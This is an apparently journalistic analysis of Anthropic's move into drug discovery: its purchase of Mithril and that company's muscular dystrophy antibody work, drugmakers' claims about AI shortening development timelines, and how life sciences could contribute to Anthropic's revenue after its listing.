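Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic's $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push*, called Anthropic a biotech company "of sorts" after the April purchase. On June 30 Anthropic said that it would look for drugs itself, starting with neglected and rare diseases. WTOP News' *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool* (2026) called them overlooked diseases. US law counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country. "Neglected" usually refers to infections such as sleeping sickness, which may affect many people, few of whom can pay much for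 a drug.

### The diseases Mithril works on

Anthropic bought Mithril in July but didn't disclose the purchase until October 27, the day after it filed its prospectus. The July date comes from *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, which also reports that Anthropic hasn't revealed the price.

Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, had written about muscular dystrophy while an entrepreneur in residence at the investment firm Atlas Venture. In the essay, *Dancing with the DGC*, Tranbarger (2025) argued that many forms of the disease remain untreatable despite recent progress with gene therapy. The DGC is the dystrophin-glycoprotein complex, a large group of proteins that anchors a muscle cell to its surroundings.

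A muscle cell needs that anchor because it pulls on its surroundings every time it contracts. One of the proteins in the complex, alpha-dystroglycan, sits on the outside of the cell and carries long sugar chains that bind to laminin, a protein in the thin supporting layer around each muscle fibre. If this binding fails, ordinary movement damages the fibres, and scar tissue and fat gradually replace them.

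Mithril has one programme for LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy and another for the alpha-dystroglycanopathies. LAMA2 is the gene for part of the laminin around muscle. Children with two faulty copies make too little of this laminin, or a version that doesn't work. The most severely affected never walk unaided, and many die young because their breathing muscles are weak. In the alpha-dystroglycanopathies, the laminin is normal, but the sugar chains that should hold it are defective.

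The LAMA2 gene is difficult to replace because its protein-coding sequence is about 9,400 DNA letters long, and the virus that gene therapists usually use for muscle can carry only about 4,700. Mithril is instead trying to repair the connection from outside the cell with a bispecific antibody, whose two arms bind different molecules. One arm attaches to the muscle cell and the other to the supporting layer, linking the two. The antibody doesn't have to enter the cell, and doctors could stop giving it if it caused harm, which they can't do with a gene therapy.

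The idea of a bridge is older than Mithril. In 2001 a group in Basel added a gene to mice with the LAMA2 disease so that they made a small artificial linking protein, which greatly improved their muscle. This makes it more plausible that Mithril's antibody could work, but 25 years later the result still hadn't led to an approved drug.

### What happened in the mice

Only the LAMA2 programme has animal results. According to 字母榜, mice on the highest dose did about twice as well as untreated mice on grip strength and some other measures of muscle strength. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group.

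The deaths are weak evidence by themselves. If the highest-dose group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the drug's favour about one time in seven. The strength results are more encouraging because they fit what the antibody is supposed to do. They may understate the benefit, since the untreated mice that died early were probably among the weakest. But twice the strength of a very sick mouse could be well short of normal, and a child would need the antibody to keep working for years in much larger muscles.

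Anthropic says the drug could be ready for human trials at the end of 2028 at the earliest, if it keeps doing well. Before then, someone has to work out how to manufacture the antibody reliably and test whether it is toxic. Mithril took less than 18 months to get from the idea to the mouse results. If the work began around the time of Tranbarger's essay in February 2025, getting from the idea to the first patient would take nearly four years, compared with 5.5 years for the typical stages given earlier. Mithril could therefore save about a year and a half, but most of that saving still depends on the next two years going to plan.

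Human trials and regulatory review then take 10.5 years on average, which would put approval in 2039, though most drugs that enter trials are never approved. Trials for rare diseases can be shorter, so approval in the early 2030s is possible.

### What Claude did at Mithril

Mithril relied on many people besides Tranbarger, so "one-person company" is an incomplete description. Atlas Venture provided the money, part-time advisers helped with the science, and 11 outside laboratories did the experiments. Tranbarger chose the direction of the research, made the plans and judged the results.

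字母榜 describes Claude's part as mostly coordination. Claude organised contracts, tracked each project, drafted emails, sorted incoming data and helped to plan experiments. It also managed the handovers between the 11 laboratories. One laboratory may make the antibody, another check its purity and a third inject it into mice, each with its own contract, forms and waiting list. If a shipment arrives without the right document, the work can stop for a week.

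In Narasimhan's terms, Claude reduced the operational delay, but it couldn't make the mice respond to the drug any faster. Small biotech companies, some with only a handful of staff, were outsourcing most of their experiments long before language models existed, so Tranbarger could probably have got the same mouse data by hiring one or two more people. That would have cost more and might have been slower. But nobody ran the programme without Claude, so the size of the saving is a guess.

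Even a modest saving could matter for diseases like these. If one person can run a programme that used to need five, investors can afford to try ideas for much smaller groups of patients. But the experiments and trials still cost the same.

### Why Anthropic wants programmes of its own

Anthropic says it runs its own drug programmes mainly to learn where drug development gets stuck. It says the best way to find those bottlenecks is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs", as quoted by Udinmwen. This makes sense because a customer who gives up on Claude halfway through a project may never explain why, and may not be allowed to show Anthropic the data. In its own projects, Anthropic's engineers can look at everything, including the failures, and publish whatever they like.

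But Anthropic doesn't need to own a drug to learn this. Its scientists already work inside the drug programmes of six partners. One is a very large drugmaker, whose problems are more typical of those Anthropic's customers face than the problems of a company with one employee. Ownership lets Anthropic decide which diseases to work on and how far to trust Claude with them. If the work succeeds, Anthropic also owns a drug, and any income from it would be a different kind of reason for ownership.

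The choice of diseases is the other half of the explanation, because Anthropic can spend money on patients whom its customers neglect. Its status as a public benefit corporation makes that easier to justify to shareholders. Muscular dystrophy is less neglected than this suggests, however. BridgeBio, an American drugmaker, reported good interim phase 3 results in October 2025 for a drug that treats one of the alpha-dystroglycanopathies. Modalis Therapeutics has been working on treating the LAMA2 disease by switching on a related gene. Also in October 2025, Narasimhan's company, Novartis, agreed to pay about $12 billion for Avidity Biosciences, which develops drugs for other muscular dystrophies.

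These companies use different methods, and patients would be better off with several attempts than with one. But Anthropic has entered a field where drug companies are already working.

### A supplier that competes with its customers

Drug companies that use Claude now share their secrets with a supplier that is looking for drugs too.

Some of the industry already sees Anthropic as a rival. A person at XtalPi, a Chinese company that uses AI and robots to discover drugs, said that a new heavyweight had made competition fiercer, according to 第一财经日报's *Anthropic收购一家一人药企，为何AI巨头纷纷杀入制药业？* (2026). The person also thought that leading AI companies need another large market now that programming has become an important one. XtalPi sells AI drug discovery to other companies, so it is worried about losing customers to Anthropic as well as about Anthropic's drugs. Big drugmakers have less to fear for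 now, because Anthropic's two programmes for rare muscle diseases take almost nothing from their sales.

Choosing rare and neglected diseases is also Anthropic's best reply to the concern that it competes with its customers, because it keeps the company away from most of what they sell. This argument will weaken if the programmes expand into other diseases. 龙 reports that Tranbarger, who now works at Anthropic, plans to start several new projects, and that the company intends to expand its life sciences work substantially and take Claude's involvement as far as human trials.

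Customers have firmer protection in Anthropic's data terms, which limit training and the reading of stored conversations. Under these terms, an Anthropic biologist couldn't go through a drugmaker's chats looking for ideas. But Anthropic didn't yet have any drugs of its own when it assured customers in early 2026 that their secret compounds were safe with Claude.

Those terms deal with stored records and don't help much with what people remember. In the six partnerships, Anthropic's scientists work directly with the partners' scientists and learn which approaches failed. They have presumably signed confidentiality agreements, but they can't deliberately forget what they learned. Customers would be safer if Anthropic promised to keep the people who work on its own drugs away from customers' projects. Amazon made a comparable promise to the European Commission in 2022, when it agreed not to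 use private data about independent sellers to compete with them.

Experience suggests that drugmakers will accept a supplier that also develops drugs if its tools are good enough. Schrödinger spent years developing its own drugs, including one for leukaemia that failed in phase 1, while the 20 largest drugmakers kept licensing its chemistry software. But customers could run that software on their own computers, whereas Claude runs on Anthropic's computers.

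### Who would own and sell a drug

Anthropic bought Mithril and made both of its projects internal programmes, so it presumably owns them. It hasn't disclosed whether Tranbarger or Atlas Venture would receive further payments if a drug succeeded. It also hasn't said who would pay for the trials or who would manufacture, price and sell the drug.

Anthropic could easily afford the trials. At the average of $340 million given earlier, they would cost less than half a percent of what it raised in its share sale, and trials for a rare disease are usually smaller. But it lacks the staff a drug company needs to run trials in many hospitals, watch for side effects after approval and negotiate with insurers, and building that organisation takes years.

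Small biotech companies usually license their drugs to larger ones, often after phase 1 or 2. If Anthropic did the same, one of its customers might end up selling the drug, which would make the two partners on it rather than competitors. Schrödinger moved in that direction in November 2025, when it decided to stop taking new drugs into trials by itself. Anthropic could also set up a separate company, or give the rights to a nonprofit if the patients couldn't pay.

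## How drugmakers describe their use of AI

Most of the large drugmakers that could license a drug from Anthropic are already its customers. Several have given Claude to nearly all their staff, and the biggest numbers in their announcements come from those deals. But most drug company employees work outside drug discovery, in jobs such as writing reports, running factories, checking contracts and visiting doctors, so these headcounts are a poor guide to how researchers use AI. The companies make fewer claims about research, and only some include a figure.

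### Claude for the whole company

Eli Lilly was the first large drugmaker to give all its employees access to Claude, according to Huxiu, whose account draws on Anthropic's prospectus. Lilly began using Claude in 2024, inside its own AI platform and programming tools. It opened Claude to about 10,000 people, mainly in research and development, in July 2025, and to the rest of the company in April 2026. More than 50,000 employees now actively use it. Huxiu also says that over 85% of full-time staff are active users in five departments: legal and compliance, technology, finance, oncology, and research and development. Those departments are unlikely to employ 50,000 people between them, so the 50,000 figure probably covers the whole company.

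These counts appear to be Anthropic's rather than Lilly's, and it isn't clear what "active" means. It might include people who use Claude once a week for a minor task. In March 2026, a month before the company-wide rollout, Fortune reported that Lilly's chief executive, Dave Ricks, found AI "not particularly good" at solving biology or chemistry problems. Lilly could hold that view and still want Claude for reading, writing and code. It didn't begin a pilot of Claude Science until October.

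Emmanuel Frenehard, Sanofi's chief digital officer, says on an Anthropic sales page that roughly 60,000 employees use an internal assistant called Concierge every day. Concierge runs on Claude, and its users work in every part of the company, from research to human resources. Frenehard also reports significant efficiency gains but doesn't put a figure on them.

Bristol Myers Squibb (BMS) announced in May 2026 that it would give Claude to more than 30,000 employees, according to Fierce Pharma's *BMS taps Anthropic's Claude for enterprise-wide AI adoption to speed R&D*. The BMS figure is for planned access, Sanofi's is for daily users and Lilly's is for active users, so the three can't be used to rank the companies. BioPharma Asia's *Bristol Myers Squibb announces strategic agreement with Anthropic* (2026) lists faster programming with Claude Code as the rollout's first priority and putting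 agents into the everyday work of developing medicines as its second.

Other drugmakers describe narrower uses. AbbVie uses Claude in a system that helps it answer doctors' questions and is exploring how to extend it to the whole company. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, began with regulatory documents. According to Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, one person can now produce documentation that used to take whole departments, and review cycles take half as long. Novo eventually wants to automate all the documents a regulator needs to approve a drug.

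At the start of 2026, drugmakers still reported the clearest gains from AI in paperwork. Seven large drugmakers and six smaller companies said it was saving them weeks on finding trial sites and patients and on drafting documents, according to Aaj TV's *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions* (2026). Industry executives said AI had yet to deliver on the hardest part of the job, finding new molecules that lead to major medical advances, according to Fick and Erman (2026), *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions*.

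### What they say about research

Ten months later, large drugmakers were claiming much more. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Reuters published interviews with senior scientists at seven of them. *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan's republication of the story, lists the seven as GSK, BMS, Novartis, Lilly, Novo, AstraZeneca and Sanofi. All said they now use AI to design molecules, pick out the most promising ones and spot safety risks. Sharon Barr of AstraZeneca said the company used AI in every part of its work, from discovery through development.

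Among the research claims that come with any detail, BMS's is the broadest. Chief executive Chris Boerner said in June that the company uses AI to screen all its small-molecule candidates, and a large share of its bigger molecules, before they reach a wet lab, MedCity News reported. Models predict properties such as how well a compound will bind or dissolve, and chemists make only the ones that score well. This saves the cost of making bad compounds. It can also rule out good ones, and the company may never find out because nobody makes the rejected compounds.

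Boerner's figure measures only how widely BMS uses the method. Robert Plenge, the chief research officer, gave Reuters an example of a result, saying that one of the company's candidates for sickle cell anaemia would not exist without its AI systems. His claim is hard for an outsider to check, but it is more useful than a count of compounds screened. BMS also runs simulations on data from its trials to decide which molecules should progress, and it is using Claude to analyse trial plans. Next, it wants to connect its models to automated laboratories.

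Novartis said AI tools helped it find five targets that it has prioritised for kidney disease. Choosing targets is the problem that Narasimhan thinks AI has largely left unsolved. Novartis won't know whether these five are good until drugs against them are tested in patients, probably in phase 2.

Sanofi's example concerns human trials, where most AI tools have saved little time so far. Sanofi said an AI-enabled approach let it skip a dose-selection study for lunsekimig, an asthma drug, and saved at least a year. Such studies compare several doses in patients before the company chooses one for the large final trials. Skipping the study removes part of what Narasimhan calls biological delay. But Sanofi is then relying on a predicted dose, and if the prediction is wrong, it may find out in a much more expensive trial.

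Genentech says it is bringing Claude into its laboratory work to prepare for autonomous laboratories, in which AI would plan an experiment, have machines run it and use the results to choose the next one. This is still mostly a plan. In Genentech's trial of the Model Hardware Standard, Claude mistook foaming samples for a software bug, which suggests that much work remains.

### Novo Nordisk's agreement with Anthropic

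Novo Nordisk extended its use of Claude to research on September 16, 2026. Its release, *Novo and Anthropic will collaborate to advance drug discovery with Claude* (2026), describes a more cautious plan than the headline suggests. Novo will first test Claude Science on specific research workflows. Its scientists will choose the problems, and the two companies will work on solutions together. Novo will also use Anthropic's models to write software, which it considers essential for using AI across the company.

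The release includes no target for time saved and no drug names. Novo also didn't disclose financial terms, as Jensen (2026) notes in *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development*.

Novo says the agreement will help it become "the world's most AI-driven healthcare company". No standard measure of this exists, so Novo could declare success at almost any point. Jensen describes drugmakers as engaged in a war of superlatives over AI. Novo has a particular reason to join in, because it once led the market for GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Wegovy, but has since lost ground. Ruberry (2026), in *Novo to partner with Anthropic on drug discovery efforts*, describes the deal as a bet that AI will help Novo win back market share.

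### Who has halved the time

The Reuters story opened with the claim that AI had cut the time to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic "by as much as half". Only Novartis and Novo gave before-and-after figures. The table lists these with Sanofi's forecast and the target Boerner announced in June.

| Company | What it times | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novartis | Project start to drug candidate, on average | 3 years | About 18 months to 2 years |
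| Novo Nordisk | Rounds of designing, making and testing molecules | About 8 rounds of 8 weeks each | 3 rounds of 4 weeks each |
| Sanofi | Early discovery, in more than 100 programmes | Present pace | Forecast: 20% to 25% less time within two years, perhaps half within five |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Drug development cycles | Not stated | Target: 30% less time |

Novartis has the strongest case because Fiona Marshall, who runs its biomedical research, gave an average rather than a best example. The saving is between a third and a half of the time needed to reach a drug candidate, so "half" is the top of the range. It doesn't cover the animal tests and manufacturing work required before a trial, so it doesn't show that molecules reach the clinic in half the time. Saving 12 to 18 months shortens a 12-year route to approval by 8% to 13%.

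Novartis's average could also make its recent projects look faster than they are. If it counts only projects that have already produced a candidate, it leaves out slow recent projects that haven't finished, and the average will rise when they do. Companies can avoid this by comparing how many projects from each starting year had a candidate after, say, two years. Marshall's figures don't allow that comparison.

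Novo's numbers imply an even bigger improvement. If the rounds run one after another, eight rounds of eight weeks take 64 weeks and three rounds of four weeks take 12, a saving of one year. The drop in the number of rounds suggests that Novo's models have become better at predicting which molecules are worth making. Faster laboratory work and better scheduling could have done as much as AI to shorten each round. Novo doesn't say how many projects the figures cover, and improving molecules in this way is only one part of early discovery.

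Sanofi hasn't halved anything yet, but Matt Truppo, who leads its computational research and AI strategy, expects it to, perhaps by 2031. He added that the same gains may take some time outside the diseases where Sanofi has the most data of its own. Boerner described BMS as "well on our way" to beating its 30% target, but gave neither a starting point nor a deadline. The target is for "cycle times", which could mean the full 12 years, where a 30% cut would be remarkable, or the time between two laboratory meetings, where it would be much less so.

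In January 2026, Reuters' *Factbox-Pharma sector doubles down on AI amid hopes of slashing costs, timelines* (2026) cited industry forecasts that AI could halve the time and cost of early development within three to five years. Novartis is well ahead of that schedule in cutting time, at least for one stage. Marshall had also suggested that AI might eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline, though it couldn't bypass safety trials in people, according to Fortune (2026). Five years is longer than the three-year stage itself, so Marshall must have been counting earlier work too, such as the search for a target.

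Outsiders disagree about how much AI has changed drug development. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports that the investment bank TD Cowen surveyed 80 biopharma leaders and insiders and found that AI was cutting preclinical costs and timelines by as much as 70%, though this is the largest saving rather than the typical one. Two months later, Axios published a much more skeptical article, Primack and Rychlewski's *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026), with the summary "Rhetoric is no substitute for results."

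### Whether more drugs follow

The number of AI-enabled drugs in human trials has risen slowly so far. In March 2026, Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow at the University of Chicago, and colleagues counted 129 of them at 69 companies. That was up about 10% from their previous count of about 117, which Reuters dates to eight months earlier. Most of the drugs are still in early development.

This doesn't contradict Novartis or Novo, because a new drug candidate typically needs another year of preclinical tests before human trials. Candidates that companies chose faster in 2026 will mostly enter trials in 2027 or later. Haque expects a sharp increase over the next one to three years. Haque doesn't know whether these drugs will succeed more often than others, and doubts that regulators will approve them sooner, because human trials and regulatory review remain bottlenecks.

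Faster discovery doesn't automatically mean more drugs, either. Suppose a company starts ten projects a year and each takes three years. If the time per project falls to 18 months, the company gets a burst of candidates at first, then returns to the same number a year as before. The increase lasts only if the company uses the time saved to start more projects.

At the costs and success rates given earlier, each extra candidate that enters phase 1 adds $94 million in trial costs on average, counting the many that fail along the way. Ten more candidates a year would therefore add almost $1 billion to a company's annual trial costs. A drugmaker that couldn't afford this might do better to use its faster methods to compare more candidates and send only the best into trials.

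### Speed, cost and private data

Drugmakers mostly talk about speed. None of the companies in the Reuters story reported how much money AI had saved it, although TD Cowen's survey and the January forecasts both included costs. Time savings are easier to announce, since reporting large cost savings invites questions about job cuts and drug prices. The cost savings may also be small so far, because drugmakers spend most of their development money on trials.

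Large drugmakers also emphasise their data, which includes decades of results on failed compounds that published papers mostly leave out. Marshall said Novartis had long had a lot of data and could now use it "in a much more sophisticated way". Truppo said that without data to train on, a model "breaks down very quickly". Through a programme called TuneLab, Lilly gives smaller biotech companies access to some of the internal AI models it has built from its data, to encourage collaboration.

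On this view, a drugmaker's advantage comes from its own records, and a general model such as Claude is a tool for working with them. The argument is convenient for companies that own such records. But Anthropic seems to accept part of it, since it is building laboratories that will produce its own data. Novo and Sanofi said they don't give AI companies such as Anthropic their private data for training, though Claude can read a Sanofi document to answer a question.

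### What they make of Anthropic's ambitions

The best-known warning against overselling AI came from Boerner at Anthropic's launch event for Claude Science. "We don't want to get over our skis", Boerner said, citing "curing cancer in our lifetime" as an example of what drug companies should be careful about promising. Boerner evidently considered the technology useful, having just signed a contract covering 30,000 employees. But many promising cancer drugs have failed, and a chief executive who promises a cure may have to explain to patients and shareholders why there isn't one.

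At the Nasdaq on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei spoke of losing his father to a disease shortly before researchers found a cure. He accepted that trials and experiments would still take time but said AI could speed them up substantially, so that fewer families would "miss a cure by a few years".

Aliza Apple, who runs TuneLab, thinks Amodei and the founders of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, overstate what AI can do now when they talk about curing all disease. She told Reuters that curing one disease would be great, "and then let's talk about the rest". That is a fair standard, but it will take years to apply to Anthropic, because the company's most advanced drug programme can't enter human trials before the end of 2028.

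Drugmakers also disagree about whether Anthropic is a supplier or a rival. GSK's chief scientific officer, Tony Wood, sees it "as another competitor". BMS and Novo see AI companies more as partners. Apple said Lilly at first saw them as vendors and increasingly sees them as collaborators, but that they can also be competitors. Apple pointed out that Anthropic had no drug programmes a year earlier, and said that what it would have in another year was "anyone's guess". Wood's answer is surprising because Anthropic's two muscle disease programmes pose little threat to GSK's sales. He may be thinking about where Anthropic is heading, or about competition for scientists and small biotech companies.

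Luca Giani of the venture capital firm Alumni Ventures expects Anthropic to buy more of those companies, partly to obtain their data. Anthropic had announced several partnerships and an acquisition in October, which Giani called "just the beginning". Venture capital firms make money when larger companies buy startups, so Giani has an interest in this being true. Anthropic didn't respond when Reuters asked about its acquisition plans and its relationship with drugmakers.

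### Several suppliers at once

Novo signed three large AI agreements in just over five months. In April, Novo Nordisk (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI that covers everything from drug discovery to sales and includes training for Novo's staff. Novo planned to finish integrating OpenAI's technology by the end of the year. In August, Novo Nordisk (2026) named Amazon Web Services (AWS) its preferred cloud provider and "strategic AI partner", and the two set up a joint centre in London to shorten the time from drug target to first human dose. The Anthropic agreement followed in September.

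All three of Novo's agreements are meant to speed up drug discovery. OpenAI's covers finding promising drug candidates and AWS's covers finding targets and designing therapies, so Claude Science will compete for the same work at Novo. The company is also building its own facilities. It has opened a $250 million research site in Massachusetts, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo opens $250m AI lab in Massachusetts*, and plans linked incubators around the world.

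Other large customers have made similar arrangements. The table combines details from Huxiu, HLTH, Axios and the companies' announcements.

| Drugmaker | What it uses from Anthropic | Other AI partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eli Lilly | Claude for all staff, Claude Science pilot | Nvidia, Isomorphic Labs, Profluent |
| Sanofi | Claude inside Concierge | OpenAI |
| Novo Nordisk | Claude for documents and software, Claude Science tests | OpenAI, AWS |
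| Bristol Myers Squibb | Claude for over 30,000 staff, trial planning | Nvidia |

Not all of these partners compete with Claude. Nvidia and Lilly are building a $1 billion drug discovery laboratory in San Francisco, where life scientists will work alongside people who build AI models, Axios reported. The laboratory will help Lilly with its own models, but Lilly would still need something like Claude for a contract or a literature review. BMS is installing Nvidia computers to train and run its own AI, according to HLTH (2026). Claude Science already uses Nvidia's biology software, so a drugmaker that buys more Nvidia equipment may find Claude more useful.

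The companies that design molecules overlap more with Anthropic. Isomorphic works with Novartis, Lilly and Johnson & Johnson. Lilly will pay the startup Profluent up to $2.25 billion for new ways to edit DNA, but only if the resulting drugs reach certain milestones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly, Profluent Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.25 Billion* (2026). Drugmakers pay mostly for results in such deals, but they pay for Claude whether or not it leads to a drug.

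OpenAI is the most direct substitute, since its models can do nearly everything that drugmakers use Claude for. HLTH (2026) lists Novo, Sanofi and Moderna among OpenAI's partners. Sanofi could probably switch quite easily. Its 60,000 daily users open Sanofi's own Concierge, and many may not know or care which model answers. Sanofi could send some of their questions to an OpenAI model without retraining anyone. Lilly also built Claude into its own platform, which should give it some of the same freedom. BMS would have more to change, because it has made Claude the "shared intelligence platform" for its staff.

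Skills do little to keep customers from switching, because another company's model could probably follow them after some editing. Switching is harder in regulated work. Once a drugmaker has tested a system that drafts or checks documents for a regulator, it has to repeat much of that testing if it changes the model, so a cheaper rival may not be worth the trouble. In research, by contrast, a scientist at Novo can give the same problem to Claude and to an OpenAI model and keep the better answer. Anthropic may therefore be hardest to replace in the paperwork that drugmakers now describe as less glamorous.

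## How life sciences could earn Anthropic money

Drugmakers already pay Anthropic for Claude, but the company doesn't say how much. The total revenue it discloses has grown so fast that even a very successful life sciences business would probably be a small part of it for years.

### Anthropic's finances at the listing

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The table gives the quarterly figures from the prospectus and its first amendment, as reported by the research firm Sacra in its company profile, *Anthropic*, and by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter loss and computing share come from subtracting the later quarters from the totals.

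| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Computing costs as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion | 72% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million | 48% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million | 58% |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on two expenses. It spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs far more than power booked years ahead. It also recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. By the measure Anthropic prefers, which also leaves out pay in shares, its profit margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

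The net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares, and when the company became more valuable, it had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss. This adjustment used no cash, and Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

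In the listing, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. Existing shareholders sold some of these, so Anthropic received about $79.4 billion before fees. It also arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including $10 billion each to Google and Nvidia. All seven supply it with chips or cloud computing, and Huxiu mentions a suspicion that some of the money will return to them as payment for computing.

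The two sales come to about $105 billion, far less than Anthropic has committed to spend on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports commitments of $900.9 billion, with about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September. Anthropic can pay part of that from revenue, and it already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Income from a drug in the 2030s would come too late to help with the earliest payments.

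Reports of Anthropic's value differ by almost half a trillion dollars. Huxiu gives $1.27 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, while ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives $1.75 trillion. Both use the same closing price of $97.17, so they must be using different share counts, about 13 billion and 18 billion. Before the price was final, Singh (2026) pointed out in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that the prospectus allows two valuations. The lower count probably covers only existing shares, and the higher one probably adds shares that employees and noteholders can still claim.

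At either valuation, investors are paying for a lot of growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue equals $67.8 billion a year, and the valuations are 19 to 26 times that. To justify that price, the company will probably need large new markets, and health care is one of the largest.

### What Anthropic tells investors about life sciences

Anthropic lists biology first in the founders' letter, and life sciences is one of only a few industries for which it gives investors a market size. Citing IQVIA, it expects the world to spend more than $2 trillion on medicines in 2026.

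Anthropic writes that its customers, biotechnology partners and own researchers use Claude to discover and develop drugs, and that it is building agents to "support scientists at each stage of that process", as quoted in pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026).

The $2 trillion is what patients, insurers and governments pay for medicines. Drug companies spend far less on research, and only part of that could go to an AI supplier. The figure therefore greatly overstates the market for Claude, though it would be a fair starting point if Anthropic expected to sell many drugs of its own.

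Anthropic gives investors no separate revenue figure or forecast for life sciences. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That is hard to reconcile with CBS News' description of curing diseases as the company's plan for growth. Drug discovery looks more like one of several markets in which Anthropic hopes to sell better models.

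### What nine large customers guarantee

The most concrete fact about life sciences in the prospectus is that nine of the world's ten largest drugmakers each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. This doesn't show that they bring in much money. At the minimum, the nine would pay $900,000 a year in total, which Anthropic earned every 13 minutes on average over the 12 months to September.

The true total is almost certainly much higher. More than 11,900 customers spent over $100,000 each, for a total of $26.1 billion, or about $2.2 million per customer. Nine drugmakers paying that average would bring in about $20 million. But a few very large accounts raise the average, since Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Without them, the average is at most $1.5 million.

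Drugmakers that have given Claude to tens of thousands of staff could easily pay more than the average customer. About 250 customers pay Anthropic over $10 million a year. If all nine drugmakers were among them, they would together pay at least $90 million a year, which is only about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue.

Life sciences customers may also be increasing their spending quickly. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900% across all its customers, meaning those it already had a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Programmers probably account for much of that increase. Eli Lilly and Bristol Myers Squibb extended Claude to most of their staff only this spring, so much of their spending may not be in the figures yet.

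### Five possible sources of income

Anthropic could earn money from drug development in at least five ways. It clearly earns from the first two now.

| Source | Does it exist? | When it could pay | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriptions | Yes | Now | Customers can switch to another supplier |
| Charges for use | Yes | Now | Prices per token keep falling |
| Services | Anthropic helps customers but reports no separate income | Within months | It needs many skilled staff |
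| Shares or royalties in customers' drugs | None disclosed | Mostly in the 2030s | Most drugs fail, and customers may refuse |
| Its own drugs | Two preclinical programmes, no income | The 2030s, unless it sells the rights earlier | Most drugs fail, and Anthropic bears the loss |

Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage charges in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of its revenue, and the remaining $6.9 billion from subscriptions, according to Sacra. Any service fees or royalties must be included in those figures or be too small to notice.

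Subscriptions alone can't make drugmakers important customers. Enterprise seats start at $20 a month on annual billing, plus usage charges. At that price, 80,000 seats would cost $19 million a year before usage, and that is roughly enough seats for Lilly's active users and the staff covered by the Bristol Myers Squibb deal. Companies of that size usually negotiate a discount.

Usage charges have much more room to grow, because an agent that works for hours can call the model thousands of times. But even a large research project can be cheap. In September 2026, about 950 Claude agents searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped to find a new enzyme system, whose function researchers are still investigating. The agents used 210 million tokens. At Opus 5.5 prices ($4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written), a customer would have paid between $840 and $4,200.

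Even at the top of that range, Anthropic would have to sell about 240,000 such searches a year to earn $1 billion. Twenty large drugmakers would each have to run 33 a day. That rate is conceivable for software that works without supervision, but somebody has to follow up the findings in a laboratory, which is expensive. In Citrini's scorpion project, about three quarters of the budget went to laboratories, and Anthropic doesn't get a share of that.

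Competition is also pushing prices down. Cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Drugmakers may use Claude more as prices fall, but they can also do the same work for less, and several already have contracts with OpenAI.

Services could bring in money quickly, since drugmakers pay consultants as soon as the work starts. Most of that money probably goes to firms such as Deloitte and Accenture. Anthropic has committed an initial $100 million to training and supporting its partners, which suggests that it wants them to install Claude so that it can sell more of it. This makes sense because Anthropic can supply software to a thousand new customers much faster than it can hire specialists to visit them.

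Anthropic would need a different kind of contract to receive shares in its customers or royalties on their drugs, because under its current terms for companies, the customer owns the results. If 100 customers' drugs entered human trials, about 8 would win approval. If each of those sold $1 billion a year, a 3% royalty would earn Anthropic $240 million a year, most of it at least a decade from now. A drugmaker that already pays for Claude would have little reason to agree to a royalty, especially if it could use a rival model without one. A small biotech company with no revenue might be glad to exchange some of its shares for free computing and help from Anthropic's scientists.

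Anthropic would keep whatever its own drugs earned, but it would also pay for the failures. If both of its muscular dystrophy programmes reached human trials and each had the usual 8% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval would be about 15%. The first programme can't start trials before the end of 2028, so even a licensing deal after phase 1 would probably not come before 2031.

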